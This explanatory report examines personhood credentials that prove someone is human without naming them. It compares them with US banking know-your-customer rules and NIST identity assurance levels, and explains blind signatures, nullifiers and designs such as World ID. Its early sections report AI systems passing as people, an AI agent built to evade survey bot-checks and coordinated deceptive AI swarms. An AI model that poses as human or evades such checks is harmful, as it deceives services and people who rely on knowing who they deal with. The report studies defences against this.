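# Lessons from banking know-your-customer rules for credentials proving personhood online

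## What are know-your-customer rules, and what is a personhood credential?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and similar firms to identify their customers, verify those identities and assess the risk each customer poses. A personhood credential is a proposed digital credential that would let someone show a website or app that they are a real person without saying who they are. Nobody has run one on anything like the scale of the banking system. Banks have checked identities for decades, so their record is a natural place to look for what tends to go wrong.

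The case for the credential starts with AI's new ability to imitate people online. An online service knows its users only through text, sound, pictures and clicks, and AI systems can now produce all of these cheaply. One operator can therefore run a thousand accounts that look like a thousand people. In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, someone poses as many separate users to gain influence or profit.

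### How well AI systems pass as people

There is strong evidence that AI systems can pass for people in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once, then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the actual person 73% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which participants mistook GPT-4o's text for human writing 77% of the time, also after five minutes. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because Jones and Bergen's judges could compare the AI with a real person, which someone who gets a message from a stranger usually can't do.

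Smaller languages offer little protection against AI passing as human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) hypothesized that the model would struggle with Finnish language and culture. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, about what guessing would give.

The evidence on voice is more mixed. The same safety report cites a finding that people took AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study with 1,768 participants, found that people still caught 71% of fake recordings, nearly the same share as in 2021. But they recognised only 64% of real voices as real in 2026, down from 73% in 2021. Widespread fakes therefore also harm real people, because others start to disbelieve them.

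Live conversation was harder for machines, at least in early 2026. No speech system tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human. All scored well below 50%, while real English speakers convinced the judges 87% of the time. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers put people on calls with an AI agent without telling them it was an AI. Some participants noticed within 30 seconds, from the voice or the body language, and others never did.

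AI systems can also act as people do. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch it across 6,000 trials. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later test with the opposite result, in which the firm Prolific ran its own detection tool on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, and the tool made no mistakes. But Prolific was testing its own product, mostly against ordinary chatbots, whereas Westwood had designed an agent that could get past such checks. Detection works in some settings, but a service that relies on it has to keep catching new agents as they appear.

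Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate and adapt to the people around them. Such agents need accounts, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, reports that verification for a fake social media account can cost as little as 8 cents. The figure comes from a University of Cambridge index that tracks sellers of the text-message codes platforms require at sign-up. Fake accounts for the US and the UK cost almost as little as Russian ones. Accounts for Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers face photo ID rules. This is a first hint that identity checks raise the price of fake accounts without ending their sale.

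Ordinary logins do little to show that a user is a person. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a login verifies that someone controls an account, and that an automated program can use valid login details as well as a person can.

### The two requirements of a personhood credential

In August 2024, researchers from MIT, OpenAI, Microsoft and other institutions defined personhood credentials in a white paper, which they revised in January 2025. They define a personhood credential as one certifying that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not had a credential from that issuer before. The issuer checks people at enrolment and could be a government or another institution that people trust. The definition has two requirements.

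One requirement for a personhood credential is the credential limit, which means that an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The issuer needs a way to tell at enrolment whether an applicant has enrolled before. It also needs expiry dates or periodic re-checks, so that a stolen or sold credential does not work forever. The limit applies per issuer, so in a country with five issuers one person could hold five credentials. The white paper intends this, because it warns against giving a single issuer too much power. It also argues that an unlimited supply of credentials would do little against deception, so it settles for a small, bounded number. Each service then sets its own cap, such as one or three accounts per credential.

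The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and services and issuers cannot link these pseudonyms to one another, even if they pool their records. A service learns that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if it needs to know, that the visitor has not already used it there. The issuer does not learn where the holder uses the credential. Cryptographic techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, are supposed to make this possible. The protection covers only the credential itself, so a website can still recognise visitors by their browser settings.

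Cryptography cannot establish that a credential was originally issued to a person, so the scheme needs an offline check. Tobin South, a co-author of the white paper, told MIT News for *3 Questions* that enrolment would require a visit in person or an existing relationship with the government, such as a tax number. He said that AIs "can't turn up at the DMV", the American driving-licence office. A passport could also serve, since its holder must have completed in-person steps to get it. Nouran Soliman, another co-author, worried in the same interview about schemes that give all the power to one issuer. South added that in some places travelling to an enrolment office could be dangerous.

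A personhood credential limits how many accounts one person can hold, but it does not guarantee that a person is doing the typing. Someone could enrol honestly, open a single dating profile and let an AI system run a romance scam from it. The white paper accepts this risk, arguing that a swindler with one profile does far less damage than one with hundreds.

### How American banks came to check identities

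The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which focused more on transactions than on customers. Murphy (2001) traces their history in *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules*. The act required records and reports of transactions in cash and foreign currency, and its regulations require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974. Two years later it held that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, gives customers no expectation of privacy in their bank records. In 1986 Congress ordered regulators to make banks set up compliance procedures, and from April 1996 banks also had to report suspicious transactions to the government.

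Many banks by then had informal procedures for getting to know their customers. On 7 December 1998 four federal regulators proposed to make such procedures compulsory. One of them was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. According to the FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), a bank would have had to:

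- determine who its customers were;
- determine where their money came from;
- work out which transactions were normal for each of them;
- monitor accounts for anything that did not fit;
- report whatever looked suspicious.

Besides fighting crime, the regulators had a practical motive. Murphy notes that some banks were already asking these questions, and a formal rule would back them up when customers challenged their right to ask.

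Nearly all the public comments opposed the plan. The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105, or about one in 2,400, were in favour. The Federal Reserve received more than 17,000, and the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks) more than 16,000. People who write to a banking regulator are not a random sample of the country, so these comments are poor evidence of average opinion. But the banks and their trade groups opposed the plan just as uniformly.

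Private citizens mostly objected to the invasion of privacy. They also told the FDIC that banks would pass the cost on to customers and that the rule would not stop money laundering. Banks complained that small institutions would struggle with the expense and that customers would leave for financial firms the rule did not cover. Some also said they already knew their customers. Murphy records that Representative Ron Paul had raised further worries about a related House bill in 1998, including legal liability for mistaken reports, misuse by bank employees and break-ins by hackers. Many of these objections could also be made to a digital identity scheme today.

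On 23 March 1999 the regulators withdrew their proposed know-your-customer rules. In a joint statement (OCC 1999), they acknowledged that most comments concerned the privacy of the information banks would gather and hold, and that many concerned the burden on banks. They also reaffirmed their support for the Bank Secrecy Act.

Identity checks came back within three years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. The present bank rule implements section 326 of that act, according to *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. The U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators proposed the rule on 23 July 2002. It requires every bank to run a customer identification program (CIP) suited to its size, location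 and type of business.

The CIP rule was narrower than the failed proposal, since it covered only the first of the five duties, finding out who the customer is. But current regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, also provide for ongoing monitoring of customers to spot suspicious transactions and keep customer information up to date. Identification and monitoring are now routine, even though a quarter of a million letters helped to defeat the proposal that included them. This history suggests that an identity scheme may expand beyond its original limits.

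### What the CIP rule requires

The text of the rule, in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, sets a looser standard than many customers probably imagine. A bank must be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. Before it opens an account for an individual, it must normally collect four things:

- a name;
- a date of birth;
- a street address, or for someone without one, a military post box or the address of a relative or other contact;
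- an identification number, which for Americans means a taxpayer number and for foreigners may be the number of a passport or another government document with a photograph.

The bank has a reasonable time after the account opens to verify the customer's identity. It may look at a document such as a driving licence or passport, or it may compare what the customer said with the files of a credit bureau or a public database, or ask another bank. The bank can choose which methods to combine based on its own judgement of risk, but it must have a plan for people who have no valid photo ID and for those who never appear in person. It must also decide beforehand when to refuse or close an account if verification fails, what customers may do with an account while the bank is still trying to verify them, and when to report a customer to the government. It must check each customer against official lists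 of suspected terrorists within a reasonable time.

The bank must then keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, so if someone banks in one place for thirty years, the record lasts at least thirty-five. The bank also writes notes on the documents it saw, the checks it made and any discrepancies it resolved, and it must keep those notes for five years after writing them.

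A bank may rely on another institution's check of a customer only if the reliance is reasonable, a federal regulator oversees the other institution, and that institution signs a contract to certify every year that it is carrying out the checks. A website that accepted a personhood credential would similarly rely on someone else's check, but the credential's definition doesn't require a regulator or a contract.

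The rule doesn't require a bank to ask whether the customer already has an account, there or elsewhere, and holding several is normal. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing into its regulations an existing relief that lets a bank skip collecting the details of a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, argues that collecting them repeatedly yields little value and a great deal of friction.

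That proposal, which the FDIC (2026) welcomed, carries out part of the White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). The order, issued on 19 May, presents unlawful immigration as a financial risk and directs regulators to consider, within 180 days, a stricter CIP rule that accounts for the risks of identity cards from foreign consulates. The November proposal would not change the CIP rule, but it would confirm that banks may ask about a business owner's immigration status where other risk factors warrant it. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed judiciously, since a later administration may examine how they justified such questions.

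Know-your-customer rules outside the United States differ in detail but are broadly similar. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, sets the international standard. Countries should require banks to identify customers, verify their identities and monitor the relationship. The FATF cannot pass laws, but it reviews how well countries comply and publicly lists those that fall short.

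### Where the two overlap

A bank and an issuer of personhood credentials want to know different things about the person in front of them.

| | KYC at a bank | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| Question at enrolment | Which person is this, and what risk do they pose? | Is this a person, and has this issuer enrolled them before? |
| Limit per person | None in the CIP rule | One credential from each issuer |
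| Records | Identifying details, for five years after the account closes | As little as the issuer can manage with |
| Afterwards | The bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones | By design, nobody can trace where the holder uses it |

These differences limit the lessons from banking. The CIP rule did not require banks to hold each person to one account, so their experience is not direct evidence of whether an issuer could enforce a credential limit. The harm caused by long-lived bank files also need not recur if someone builds a credential system that really keeps no trail.

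Before any cryptography starts, an issuer has to do what a bank does, which is to examine an applicant's evidence and decide whether to accept them. Forged papers can fool either of them, and both will turn away honest people whose papers are not in order. A bank earns money from the customers it accepts and risks penalties for accepting the wrong ones, and how carefully it checks depends on that balance. An issuer will also have to balance incentives, but the definition of the credential does not settle what they are. A genuine person who has passed every check can also sell access to the resulting bank account or credential. The banking record is therefore evidence about enrolment, issuers' incentives and the sale of access for personhood credentials.

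## How would a personhood credential prove a person without naming one?

A personhood credential works in stages so that a website should learn almost nothing about a person, even though the issuer may learn a good deal. At enrolment, the issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before. At issuance, the applicant's phone or browser receives data that only the issuer could have produced. When a website later requests proof, the phone or browser responds without involving the issuer.

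A plain digital signature would be enough if privacy did not matter. The issuer would sign a statement that the owner of a certain key is a person, and the owner would show it everywhere. But the statement would look the same each time, so websites could compare copies and the issuer would recognise the statement it had signed. Estonia's national ID card already lets citizens sign contracts online. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), the white paper that defined the credential, notes that such systems do not try to hide which cardholder is acting. Cryptographers know two ways to hide the holder's identity. The issuer can sign single-use tokens without seeing them, or the holder can keep one lasting credential private and prove facts about it.

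### Signing a token the issuer cannot see

A blind signature is a signature on a message that the signer cannot read and will not recognise later. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed it in the early 1980s for untraceable payments. The usual version uses RSA, a signature method based on remainders. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a whole number smaller than n to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, gives back the original number. For example, this works with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7.

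Suppose Ana has passed the issuer's checks and wants a token.

1. Her browser picks a random token, m = 5, and a random blinding factor, r = 2. It sends the issuer m × rᵉ = 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The issuer signs the 7 by raising it to the power d. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28.
3. The browser removes the blinding. The 28 equals mᵈ × r, because raising rᵉ to the power d gives r back. Dividing by 2 leaves 14, the signature on the original token.
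4. Ana's browser gives a website the token 5 and the signature 14. The website computes 14³ = 2,744, gets a remainder of 5, and accepts the token as one the issuer signed.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the website saw 5 and 14. More computing power would not help the issuer connect them, because other tokens could also have produced the 7. For example, a token of 2 with a blinding factor of 26 would have done so. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and real systems scramble the token with a hash function before signing, since otherwise anyone could multiply two valid signatures to make a third.

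Tokens are easy to copy, so each website has to record the tokens it has accepted and refuse repeats. The issuer enforces the limit on each person by counting the tokens it signs for them. If it signs fifty for Ana, she can look like fifty different visitors. A website also can't detect when a banned visitor comes back with a fresh token.

### Catching a second sign-up

A nullifier lets a service recognise a returning holder without learning who it is. Ana's phone keeps the same random secret, x, for the life of the credential. When she signs up for a service, the phone combines x with the service's name. In one common form, a public rule turns the name into a number h, and the nullifier is the remainder when hˣ is divided by a prime number. Suppose the prime is 23, a forum's name becomes 3, and a dating site's name becomes 8.

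| Holder | Secret | Nullifier at the forum | Nullifier at the dating site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Ben | 5 | 13 | 16 |

If Ana tries to open a second forum account, her phone produces 2 again and the forum turns her down. If the forum and the dating site pool their records, they have one list with 2 and 13 and another with 12 and 16, but nothing on either list connects Ana's 2 with her 12. The services could try every possible secret with numbers this small, but real secrets have far too many possible values for that.

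The issuer must not know the secret either, or it could work out Ana's nullifier at every service. Her phone therefore sends the secret in a form the issuer can't read, and the issuer signs that. The secret also shouldn't be built from a passport number or date of birth, because banks and others hold long lists of those and could try them one by one.

The forum still needs a reason to believe that the 2 came from a genuine credential. Ana could have typed it in. A zero-knowledge proof settles this without revealing the secret. The simplest kind shows that she knows a number x for which 3ˣ leaves 2 after division by 23:

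1. Her phone picks a random number, 9, and sends the remainder of 3⁹, which is 18.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone computes 9 + 3 × 7 = 30. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 8.
4. The forum checks that 3⁸ and 18 × 2³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 6.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge, so a cheat succeeds about one time in eleven, and almost never with the much larger numbers used in practice. The random 9 hides the secret 7. Anyone who knew beforehand that the challenge would be 3 could choose the answer 8 and work backwards to 18 without knowing the secret, so a record of the exchange reveals nothing about it.

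A personhood credential needs the same kind of proof for a longer statement: the phone holds a secret, an accepted issuer signed it, the credential has not expired, and this nullifier comes from that secret and this service's name. The proof covers only what the phone holds, so it would still succeed if Ana had sold the phone.

### Biometrics: World ID

To check that Ana is a person and that she doesn't already have a credential, an issuer relies on what Adler and colleagues call a root of trust. They list government IDs, biometrics and social graphs (records of who knows whom). Biometrics have got furthest in practice, through World (formerly Worldcoin), which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded.

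People enrol at an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. According to the company's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into an iris code, checks that the code is new, encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, says the code is 12,800 digits long. The phone then holds the credential and uses zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers to respond to services.

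World says that this whole process happens on the device. This seems inconsistent with the duplicate check, which needs some record of everyone who came before to recognise a returning person. According to a note attached to an April 2026 release from World, the iris codes moved to a system of secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a fragment of the data and compare codes jointly without any of them seeing a whole code. The Orb may well delete its photographs, but something derived from each iris has to be kept. Regulators in several countries have issued orders against World over its handling of this data.

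World's network had nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, or about one person in 450 worldwide, when it launched its tools for AI agents in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Some larger figures count app users instead. Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million app users in February 2026, but just over 17 million verified people. By October, anyone in more than 150 countries could download a separate World ID app, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that the full "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) found that World had struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up.

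To make the trip to enrol worthwhile, World has rewarded people with its cryptocurrency, and Tinder gave verified users five free profile boosts. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that World's revenue is meant to come from apps, which will pay a fee for proof that their users are human. Like a bank, World would earn more as more people enrol. Its incentive to be strict is to protect its reputation with the services that pay it.

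On 18 October 2026 World announced its first product for a particular industry, World ID for banking and finance. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), it bundles three existing tools: the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit, the toolkit for AI agents. The Zoom tool compares the signed photograph from the person's visit to the Orb, a live selfie from their phone and the video that others on the call see. If all three match, a blue badge appears. The tool does not check the sound.

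According to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, the badge signals both that participants are human and that they are who they claim to be. A bank worried about a deepfake of its finance director needs both assurances, but the second removes the anonymity that a personhood credential would preserve. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

The early adopters are weak evidence that the finance industry wants this, because some of them have a financial reason to help World ID spread. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) points out that some of the first firms, or their crypto arms, had bought World's token. Bain Capital Crypto bought tokens in 2025, and Pantera Capital led a further sale in July 2026. The tokens in the July sale were locked, so the buyers could not sell them for a time (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises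 $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

AgentKit lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, as PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* describes. An online shop that blocks automated visitors could then admit an agent because it acts for a verified person. World and the login company Okta also plan to limit agent traffic per person, so that someone who runs a hundred agents would not get a hundred people's share. Used this way, the credential ties each agent to a person and caps how much that person's agents can do, instead of separating people from machines.

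### State identity: the Clear Human Web

European governments already keep registers of their residents. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds a state-signed identity record called person identification data (PID). The PID must be unique within the member state, so the state does the duplicate check that World does with irises. The European Commission has written that having a PID would be enough to indicate a human user, provided a rate limit prevents re-use.

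Websites can't simply ask to see it, for two reasons. They could recognise the same record the next time it appeared, and anyone who wants to query a wallet must first register with the authorities. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, therefore proposes to put one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites. The scheme works in periods of, say, a month:

1. At the start of a period, Ana's browser asks the issuer for tokens. Her wallet shows the PID with her name and other details withheld, along with a pseudonym that the wallet has generated for this issuer.
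2. The issuer checks that the PID is genuine and that the state has not revoked it. It notes the pseudonym and blind-signs k tokens.
3. When Ana visits a participating site, her browser hands over one token. The site checks the signature without contacting the issuer, refuses any token it has already seen, and opens a session in which she can read freely.
4. At the end of the period the issuer changes its key, and any leftover tokens expire.

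The site learns only that an issuer it trusts signed the token. If Ana lets a program spend her tokens, the site can't tell the program from her. Porcelli deliberately accepts this because the program uses up Ana's quota.

Sites check tokens separately, so a token works once at each site, and a dishonest site could use the token Ana gives it to enter another site. Her browser can prevent this by requesting a token that works at only one site. But then it has to contact the issuer when she visits, and if the issuer and the site shared records, they could use the timing to guess who she is.

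### How many visitors one person can be

Porcelli derives a limit on how many separate visitors one person can appear to be. Let N be the number of sessions that a person can open on one site in one period. If the site accepts tokens from several issuers, and issuer i signs kᵢ tokens for each person per period, then

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …

with one term for every issuer that the site accepts. A site that accepts three issuers with quotas of 40, 40 and 20 could therefore see one person as up to 100 visitors.

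The quota has to allow ordinary browsing while limiting how many visitors one person can pose as. Someone who opens 200 sessions a month across the web needs 200 tokens, but a spammer could use that many to pose as 200 visitors on a single forum. Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what ordinary reading needs. The scheme would still stop a crawler with no person behind it from fetching millions of pages, but it would do much less against someone who wants fifty votes in a poll. For comments and votes, Porcelli says, a site needs a lasting pseudonym for each visitor, which a nullifier would provide.

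The bound holds only if every issuer the site accepts is honest. An issuer that signs without checking the PID, or signs more than its published quota, lets machines or extra identities into every site that accepts it. The remedy is to remove the issuer from the list of accepted issuers, which stops its tokens from working. Nobody has settled who would keep that list.

Each person must also have only one pseudonym at each issuer, but the current European wallet design does not enforce this. The issuer counts tokens against the pseudonym, yet the design requires wallets to let users hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer and delete them at will. Nothing ties a pseudonym to the PID that the wallet shows alongside it. With k = 200, someone who creates five pseudonyms can show the same PID five times and collect 1,000 tokens. A person may also have more than one wallet, each with its own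 pseudonyms.

An issuer could instead count how often it sees the same PID, but only if it can recognise the PID each time. A planned privacy improvement would prevent this by giving wallets many copies of the PID and having them show each copy only once. The scheme needs a pseudonym that the wallet limits to one per person. The Commission's technical framework keeps this as a requirement, but the present design does not support it.

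### Where the European wallets stand

The wallets are due by the end of December 2026. When Porcelli last revised the paper, on 31 October, the rules for registering the parties that query wallets did not yet apply. They apply from 24 December, so nobody could run the Clear Human Web as designed at the start of December. The web half already exists, since Cloudflare and Apple use the same kind of token, under a standard called Privacy Pass, to show that a visitor has solved a puzzle or owns a genuine device.

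Age checks may arrive before personhood credentials. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make an age verification system available by the end of the year. An approved provider gives the user's app a batch of proofs of age, which websites can check without registering. The Clear Human Web would work similarly, but its personhood issuer, unlike the age provider, would sign each proof without seeing it.

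A better version would drop the issuer and the tokens. The wallet would prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid PID and derive one pseudonym for each site and period, so k would equal 1. The published proof system runs on a phone in under a second, but it always reveals at least one detail from the record and cannot yet produce the pseudonyms. The EU's reference wallet app also does not enable it, and wallet support is now a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

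### Accounts and phone numbers: PACT and MoLE

Another approach uses the accounts, subscriptions and phone numbers that most people already have. In June 2026 Mozilla and Cloudflare announced PACT, a plan to build anonymous credentials into web browsers. The protocol work behind it, called MoLE ("Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements"), so far consists of drafts by individual engineers. A company that already has the user as a customer or account holder vouches for the user's browser. The browser then proves to other sites in zero knowledge that it holds such an endorsement, without revealing which account the endorsement is based on. The drafts also allow an endorsement based on a digital identity document.

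Enrolment would be easy, because nobody would have to visit an Orb or install a state wallet. But, as Porcelli objects, an account or a phone number costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user. The University of Cambridge index of fake-account sellers recorded text-message verification on sale for as little as 8 cents. An endorsement that required a long-standing paid subscription would cost more to fake, but fewer people would have one.

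MoLE's nullifier also differs from the one in Ana's example because it depends on the credential and the period but not on the site. Ana would produce the same number at the forum and the dating site, so the two sites could tell she was the same person. Limiting each credential to one site per period would prevent this, but it would make the credential nearly useless for ordinary browsing. Porcelli proposes including the site's name in the calculation instead.

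### Vouching through social ties

Existing members can also vouch for a newcomer by confirming that they know this person, which replaces a document or a scan. One operator can invent a thousand members who all vouch for each other, but has to persuade real people to vouch for any of them. The fake members therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else, and SybilGuard, a research design first presented in 2006, uses this pattern to limit how many of them the network accepts. The protection weakens if real people vouch carelessly or for money. Vouching might also help people who lack identity documents.

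Most designs still rely on an issuer because, as the computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002, Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority. SybilGuard's designers conceded that an authority issuing one credential per human would easily control such attacks. But they doubted that the whole world would trust a single authority, and expected requests for sensitive information to scare users away.

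### The designs side by side

| | World ID | Clear Human Web | PACT and MoLE | Vouching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Anyone who can reach an Orb and has a phone | Anyone with a PID in a European wallet | Anyone with a suitable account, subscription or phone number | Anyone whom existing members know |
| What stops a second enrolment | A comparison with earlier iris codes | One PID per person in each member state, though wallets allow extra pseudonyms | The cost of another account or number | The difficulty of winning links to real people |
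| What a site learns | A valid proof and a nullifier; on Zoom, also that the face matches | That an issuer it trusts signed the token | A valid endorsement and a nullifier that is the same at every site | Depends on the design |
| Status in late 2026 | In use, with about 18 million people verified | A proposal that waits for the wallets | Announced, with early drafts | Mostly research and small schemes |

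A service could accept several of these at once, but by Porcelli's sum, one person could then open more accounts. If a forum allows one account per credential and accepts World ID, a wallet-based credential and a phone-based one, Ana can open three accounts. If she can buy more phone numbers for a few cents each, the limit on her accounts is only as strong as the phone check.

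## What do identity assurance levels guarantee, and how far does AI weaken them?

A personhood credential is only as reliable as the check behind it. NIST, the US standards body, sorts identity proofing into three identity assurance levels (IALs). Identity proofing is the process of establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules, which replaced a 2017 version after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments (NIST, 2025). Federal agencies must use the standard, and private organisations may adopt it.

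An identity assurance level (IAL) describes the steps the checker took. NIST sets error limits for some of the tools but gives no overall error rate for any level, so an account's IAL2 status doesn't show how likely the account is to be false.

### From application to account

NIST calls the organisation that checks identities a credential service provider. The provider does much the same job as the issuer of a personhood credential, but normally knows its users by name. Suppose Ana applies to a provider online with her driving licence.

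1. **Resolution.** The provider collects the licence and some basic details, and works out which single person among those it serves they describe.
2. **Validation.** It checks that the licence is genuine and that the details are right, by asking the office that issued it or a regulated source such as a credit bureau. It must also check that Ana is not listed as dead.
3. **Verification.** It checks that the applicant is the person to whom the licence belongs. It might compare her face with the portrait, or post a code to her address and ask her to enter it.
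4. **Enrolment.** It opens an account, links it to a means of logging in, and notifies Ana at an address or phone number it has confirmed. If someone else enrolled in her name, this is her chance to object.

Validation and verification catch different frauds. A stolen licence is genuine, so it should pass validation and fail verification. A forged licence with the forger's own photograph should fail validation but pass verification, since the face matches. NIST no longer lets providers verify people by asking personal questions, such as where they used to live.

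### Grades of evidence and the three levels

NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence comes from an organisation that can reasonably be expected to have confirmed the person's identity by a formal procedure. Bank accounts, phone accounts and student cards can qualify. Strong evidence, such as a plastic driving licence, must also carry a photograph or another biometric, and its issuer must follow written procedures under recurring public oversight.

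Superior evidence adds a digital signature that a computer can check, and its issuer must have confirmed the person's physical existence at an attended enrolment. NIST's examples are passports, driving licences held on a phone and the identity record in a European wallet. If the provider can't check the signature, the document can count only as strong evidence.

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
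| Evidence | One piece of any grade; fair evidence must allow a digital check or show a portrait | One superior, or two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Trained agent | Optional | Optional | Required, on premises or at a kiosk the provider controls |
| Biometric sample | Optional | Optional | The provider must collect and keep one |
| Attacks it is meant to limit | Mass automated enrolment, synthetic identities, use of leaked personal data | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and basic trickery | Also advanced forgery, theft and trickery, and later denials by the person who enrolled |

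IAL3 requires no stronger identity documents than IAL2. The extra assurance comes from a live meeting between an agent and the applicant, held on equipment the applicant doesn't control. If the agent attends by video, the applicant still has to travel to a kiosk.

IAL2 doesn't require face comparison. An applicant can reach it by returning a code mailed to a home address that the provider has confirmed with an official source. Temoshok and colleagues consider this a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks because it imposes a delay, though a relative could intercept the letter.

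### Checks that rest on other checks

A bank account can count as fair evidence because the bank had to identify its customer under the CIP rule. At IAL1, it can be the only evidence. Ana could prove she controls the account by logging in, or by reporting the amount of a tiny payment the provider sends there. The provider would still have to confirm her name and official number with another source.

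The bank may not have seen any identity documents either, since the CIP rule lets it compare a customer's details with a credit bureau's file. NIST's examples of synthetic identity fraud include opening a credit card under a fake name to create a credit file. The next organisation to check that name may then find a file that appears to confirm it. So three records that look like separate pieces of evidence can all originate from the same false claim.

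IAL2 reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence alongside the bank account. An issuer of personhood credentials that wanted easy enrolment would be tempted to accept the account alone. If it did, it would repeat any errors the bank had made, without the bank's later chances to notice them.

### Unique within one population

NIST's resolution step resembles the credential limit, but its aim is only to establish a unique identity "in the population served" by one provider. Providers need not compare their lists. A provider may even let one person hold several accounts if it tracks which accounts belong together and shows that person the full list.

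This is compatible with a limit of one credential from each issuer, but it does not support a promise of one credential per person everywhere. It also works on identities, and someone with a real name and a convincing invented one has two identities.

A biometric search through all earlier applicants could expose the second identity. NIST permits such searches but does not require them. It limits false matches to one case in 1,000 and requires a person to review the result before the provider turns anyone away. If an issuer enrolled ten million people at that error rate, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 honest applicants. Its staff would have to separate them from the real duplicates, and NIST gives twins as an example of how hard that can be.

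NIST's levels also fit personhood credentials poorly because all three require the provider to collect a government identifier, such as a Social Security, passport or driving-licence number. A personhood credential need not involve one, as World's iris checks show. NIST's scale has a place for pseudonymous accounts that nobody has checked and three levels for people the provider has identified, but no level for someone the provider has checked without identifying them.

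An issuer that doesn't collect the official number loses an easy way to spot duplicates, because NIST expects providers to use that number to link one person's accounts. The most likely substitute is a biometric, which many people would find more intrusive than a number. The issuer could instead collect the number and withhold it from websites. That would satisfy the credential's definition, but the issuer would hold a list of its members' official identities.

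### Deepfakes at enrolment

Remote proofing depends on pictures and video from a device that the applicant controls. Generative AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. Some attackers insert them between the camera and the software that examines the image, which NIST calls an injection attack. Temoshok and colleagues write that all types of remote proofing, including a live video call with a trained agent, are vulnerable in some way. Liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera, make such attacks harder but do not prevent all of them.

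The 2025 revision therefore added controls. For every remote check that uses images or video, the provider must:

- look for signs that the images do not come from a genuine camera;
- analyse everything the applicant submits for traces of forgery;
- test its automated detection tools on known forgeries and on genuine images, and record how many forgeries they miss.

In live video sessions, agents must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move. NIST recommends, but does not require, that providers authenticate the camera or the device.

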